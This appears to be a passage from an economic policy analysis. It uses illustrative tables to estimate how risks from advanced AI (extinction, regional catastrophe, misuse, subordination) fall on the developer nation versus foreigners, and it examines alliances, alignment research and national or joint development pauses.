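The table combines the four classes using illustrative inputs. Losses are on the usual scale, where death is 1. At most one of the outcomes happens, and there is a 60 per cent chance that none does.

| Outcome | Chance | Loss per person at home | Loss per person abroad | Expected loss at home | Expected loss abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
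| Regional catastrophe | 5% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Misuse abroad | 10% | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| Subordination | 20% | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Total | 40% | – | – | 0.0515 | 0.117 |

The expected loss per person is 0.0655 higher abroad than in the developer nation. This excess makes up 56 per cent of the risk to foreigners, and the other 44 per cent equals the risk to people in the developer nation.

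Subordination accounts for 92 per cent of the excess. If we set the loss from subordination lower, at 0.05, the excess falls to 23 per cent of the risk to foreigners. If we set it at zero, the excess falls to about 10 per cent. Two people could therefore agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about whether most of the risk is external, because one cares more about national independence.

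A loss of 0.30 is at the high end. The earlier guess was that coercion on particular matters is a few hundredths as bad as death and permanent rule at least a tenth as bad. Suppose three-quarters of the 20 per cent chance is coercion with a loss of 0.03, and the rest is permanent rule with a loss of 0.10. The average loss is then just under 0.05, and the excess is 23 per cent. If permanent rule has a loss of 0.30 instead, the excess is 33 per cent. With these probabilities, an excess of a fifth to a third seems easier to defend than one above half.

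The regional and misuse rows matter much less. In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists thought disasters with survivors were about three times as likely as extinction. Raising the chance of a regional catastrophe to 15 per cent to match that ratio would increase the excess only from 56 to 58 per cent. For someone who did not count subordination as a loss, the same change would double the excess, from 10 to 20 per cent. Better evidence about pandemics would still help to prevent them.

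For the United States, the headcount share stays between 96 and 98 per cent whatever the loss from subordination, but this small change can mean a large difference in incentives. The American share of the total loss is 3.8 per cent if subordination counts as no loss and 1.9 per cent if it counts as a loss of 0.30. If a safeguard reduced every row of the table by the same proportion, a global planner who valued every life equally would value it at 27 times what it was worth to Americans in the first case and 54 times in the second.

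The excess is the better guide to the separate decision of whether to build the AI. If the AI would give everyone a benefit worth 0.08 on the same scale, a selfish American government would build it, because Americans' expected loss is only 0.0515. The planner would refuse, because the world's average expected loss is 0.114. If subordination were given no weight, the world average would be 0.057 and both would build it.

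### Changing the chance of extinction

A higher chance of extinction makes a smaller share of the risk external because it adds the same amount to the expected losses at home and abroad. The table keeps the other three probabilities fixed and uses the survey figures for the first row of the example. It gives the excess as a percentage of the expected loss abroad for four values of the loss from subordination.

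| Chance of extinction | Source of the figure | Loss 0.30 | Loss 0.10 | Loss 0.05 | No loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Superforecasters, 2022 | 93% | 83% | 75% | 51% |
| 3% | AI specialists, 2022 | 68% | 45% | 33% | 15% |
| 5% | The example | 56% | 33% | 23% | 10% |
| 10% | AI researchers' median, 2024 | 39% | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| 18.3% | AI researchers' mean, 2024 | 26% | 12% | 8% | 3% |

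On the superforecasters' view, at least half of the risk to foreigners is excess, even if subordination is harmless. On the researchers' mean estimate, the excess is never more than about a quarter. The more someone worries about extinction, therefore, the more reason they have to expect that self-interest could lead governments to act. Someone who dismisses that risk has more reason to worry about whose interests the AI will serve.

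The last two rows probably understate the excess, because the researchers' figures include disempowerment. If half of the 10 per cent were disempowerment with a loss of 0.30 everywhere, the excess with the same loss from subordination would be 50 per cent instead of 39. The survey figures also cover different periods, and the AI Impacts question gives no end date. A proper calculation would use the same period for every class.

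### Changing the harm that returns home

The example already assumes that some harm from regional disasters and misuse reaches the developer nation. The next table shows the effect of changing that assumption, and then of assuming that some of the loss from subordination also reaches the developer nation. The chance of extinction is 5 per cent and the loss from subordination abroad is 0.30.

| Assumption | Expected loss at home | Excess |
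|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0.0515 | 56% |
| No harm from regional disasters or misuse reaches home | 0.05 | 57% |
| Regional disasters and misuse are as bad at home as abroad | 0.057 | 51% |
| The loss at home from subordination is a quarter of the loss abroad | 0.0665 | 43% |
| A small group also rules at home in 30% of cases of subordination | 0.0695 | 41% |
| Subordination benefits each person at home by 0.02 | 0.0475 | 59% |

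Disease and malicious software have little effect on the total, even if they cross every border. The risk of a loss from subordination affects the total more. The fourth row could represent sabotage or sanctions by countries that resist, and the fifth could represent a seizure of power that leaves Americans no freer than anyone else.

However, none of these changes makes foreigners safer. Their expected loss is 0.117 in every row, and the excess falls only because people at home lose more. The larger loss at home may persuade the developer nation's government to act, and foreigners would benefit if it did.

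### The United States, China and an alliance

In the example, China would have the same excess as the United States if losses per person were equal. They would probably differ somewhat, because a war over Taiwan, for example, would do more damage to China's economy than to the American one. But doubling China's loss from a regional catastrophe, from 0.02 to 0.04, would lower the excess only from 56 to 55 per cent.

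Which country leads makes more difference. If the United States came to dominate, China's nuclear weapons and its own AI would give it some protection. Suppose a Chinese person would lose 0.05 from American domination, 0.04 from a regional catastrophe and 0.01 from misuse. That person's expected loss from American AI is 0.063, of which 18 per cent is excess. If the average for all foreigners, including the Chinese, is still 0.117, the average for those outside China is 0.129, of which 60 per cent is excess. The Chinese would therefore have the least reason to object, although they have more bargaining power than any other foreigners.

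The calculation for an alliance requires its population and its share of the world's income. The table uses the original losses and an alliance of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia. It assumes that no member can subordinate another.

| Developer | Share of humanity | Share of world income | External share, every life equal | External share, weighted by income |
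|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 25% | 98% | 87% |
| China | 17% | 20% | 92% | 90% |
| Alliance | 13% | 50% | 94% | 69% |

The alliance has fewer people than China, so more of the loss falls outside its borders if every life counts equally. But it has far more income (the income shares are approximate), which matters more in determining who will pay for safety. The programme that cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points was worth $3.4 trillion to Americans. If we scale the value of a life to income, the programme is worth nearly $7 trillion to the alliance. If it cost $5 trillion, the United States would refuse to pay for it alone, but the alliance would find it worthwhile, provided its members could agree on who paid.

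The alliance does much less to reduce the risk of subordination. It protects some 700 million people in allied countries, which reduces the world's total expected loss by about 5 per cent compared with American leadership alone. Adding India would raise the reduction to 15 per cent because its population is so large. An alliance meant mainly to share the cost of safety should therefore recruit rich countries, while one meant to limit domination needs populous ones. Such an alliance's members would also have to prevent it from dominating everyone outside it.

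The alliance's members might not be equal. If the United States could still dictate to its allies, each of them might lose 0.10 from subordination. The average expected loss inside the alliance would rise from 0.0515 to 0.065, and the excess would fall from 56 to 44 per cent. The risk would look more evenly shared, but the allies would be worse off and nobody outside would be safer. Europeans should therefore ask what terms they would get inside the alliance before they assume that what makes the United States safer also makes them safer.

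### When alignment changes the mix

So far each probability has changed on its own, but an action that makes one outcome less likely can make another more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that avoiding one extreme outcome does not rule out the others, and that several can happen together.

Overlap between outcomes has little effect on the total by itself. Suppose extinction and subordination were independent, with a 1 per cent chance of both. People who were already subordinate would lose a total of 1 when they died, not 1.3, so the expected loss abroad would fall from 0.117 to 0.114 and the excess from 56 to 55 per cent. The effect is larger if one outcome causes another. Suppose there were an added 2 per cent chance that rivals fought a war to prevent domination, and that the war killed three in ten people everywhere. Each side's expected loss would rise by 0.006, and the excess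 would fall to 53 per cent, although everyone would be in more danger.

Better alignment has the opposite effect. Suppose safety research halves the chance of extinction to 2.5 per cent. If subordination stays equally likely in the cases where humanity survives, its overall probability rises slightly, to 20.5 per cent.

| | Before the research | After the research |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss at home | 0.0515 | 0.0265 |
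| Expected loss abroad | 0.117 | 0.094 |
| Excess | 56% | 72% |

The research benefits people abroad nearly as much as people in the developer nation, by about 0.023 each compared with 0.025. The excess still rises by 16 points, because the research removes mostly shared risk. A rising excess is therefore not always bad for other countries. If the chance of extinction fell to zero and the rest of the example stayed the same, the excess would be 98 per cent of a much smaller expected loss.

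Foreigners could lose from alignment only if it made subordination much more likely. If the loss from subordination is 0.30, each percentage point taken off the chance of extinction would have to add more than 3.3 points to the chance of subordination. If the loss is 0.10, it would have to add more than 10 points.

Alignment could raise the risk of subordination if governments had been afraid to use unreliable AI to coerce other countries and alignment removed that fear. Suppose it halved the chance of extinction from 5 to 2.5 per cent but doubled the chance of subordination from 10 to 20 per cent. If extinction counts as a loss of 1 and subordination as a loss of 0.3, foreigners would gain 0.025 from the first change and lose 0.03 from the second, while people in the developer nation would keep the whole gain. Other countries would still want the research, but with a limit on what the aligned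 AI could do to them.

### When one nation holds back

Restraint can also move risk from one nation's AI to another's. In one outcome of the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader pauses and its rival keeps racing. A pause by the United States or China could then make domination by the other more likely.

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development.

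The next table shows what could happen under three policies. Its probabilities are again invented, and it leaves out regional disasters and misuse. An American loses 0.10 if China dominates, a Chinese person loses 0.10 if the United States does, and people elsewhere lose 0.30 in either case.

| | Neither pauses | Only the United States pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 5% | 4% | 2% |
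| Chance of American domination | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of Chinese domination | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Expected loss for an American | 0.055 | 0.06 | 0.025 |
| Expected loss for a Chinese person | 0.07 | 0.045 | 0.03 |
| Expected loss for someone elsewhere | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.065 |

An American government would refuse to pause alone, because the added danger from China would outweigh the lower chance of extinction. Everyone else would want it to pause. People in third countries would benefit from the lower chance of extinction, while their total chance of being dominated by somebody would stay at 25 per cent. If pausing alone raised the chance of extinction, as badly timed restraint does in some of Gan's results, people in third countries would be worse off too.

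The table also complicates how much harm to attribute to American AI. If China would take America's place, an American decision to continue does not make a Bangladeshi any more likely to be subordinate. Subordination then no longer counts as a harm of that decision, and the excess in the original example falls from 56 per cent to about 10 per cent. But a Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States. If both governments accept it, neither takes responsibility for the danger of domination, because each assumes the other would create it anyway.

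A joint pause avoids this problem because neither nation has to give up its lead. In the table it more than halves the expected loss for Americans and Chinese people, so selfish governments would have good reason to agree to it if each could check that the other was complying. It also nearly halves the loss for people elsewhere, but they would still face a 15 per cent chance of subordination, compared with a 2 per cent chance of extinction. The two developer nations could make AI much safer for themselves while leaving most of the risk of subordination in place, because a treaty that only slows AI does not limit what either may do with it afterwards.
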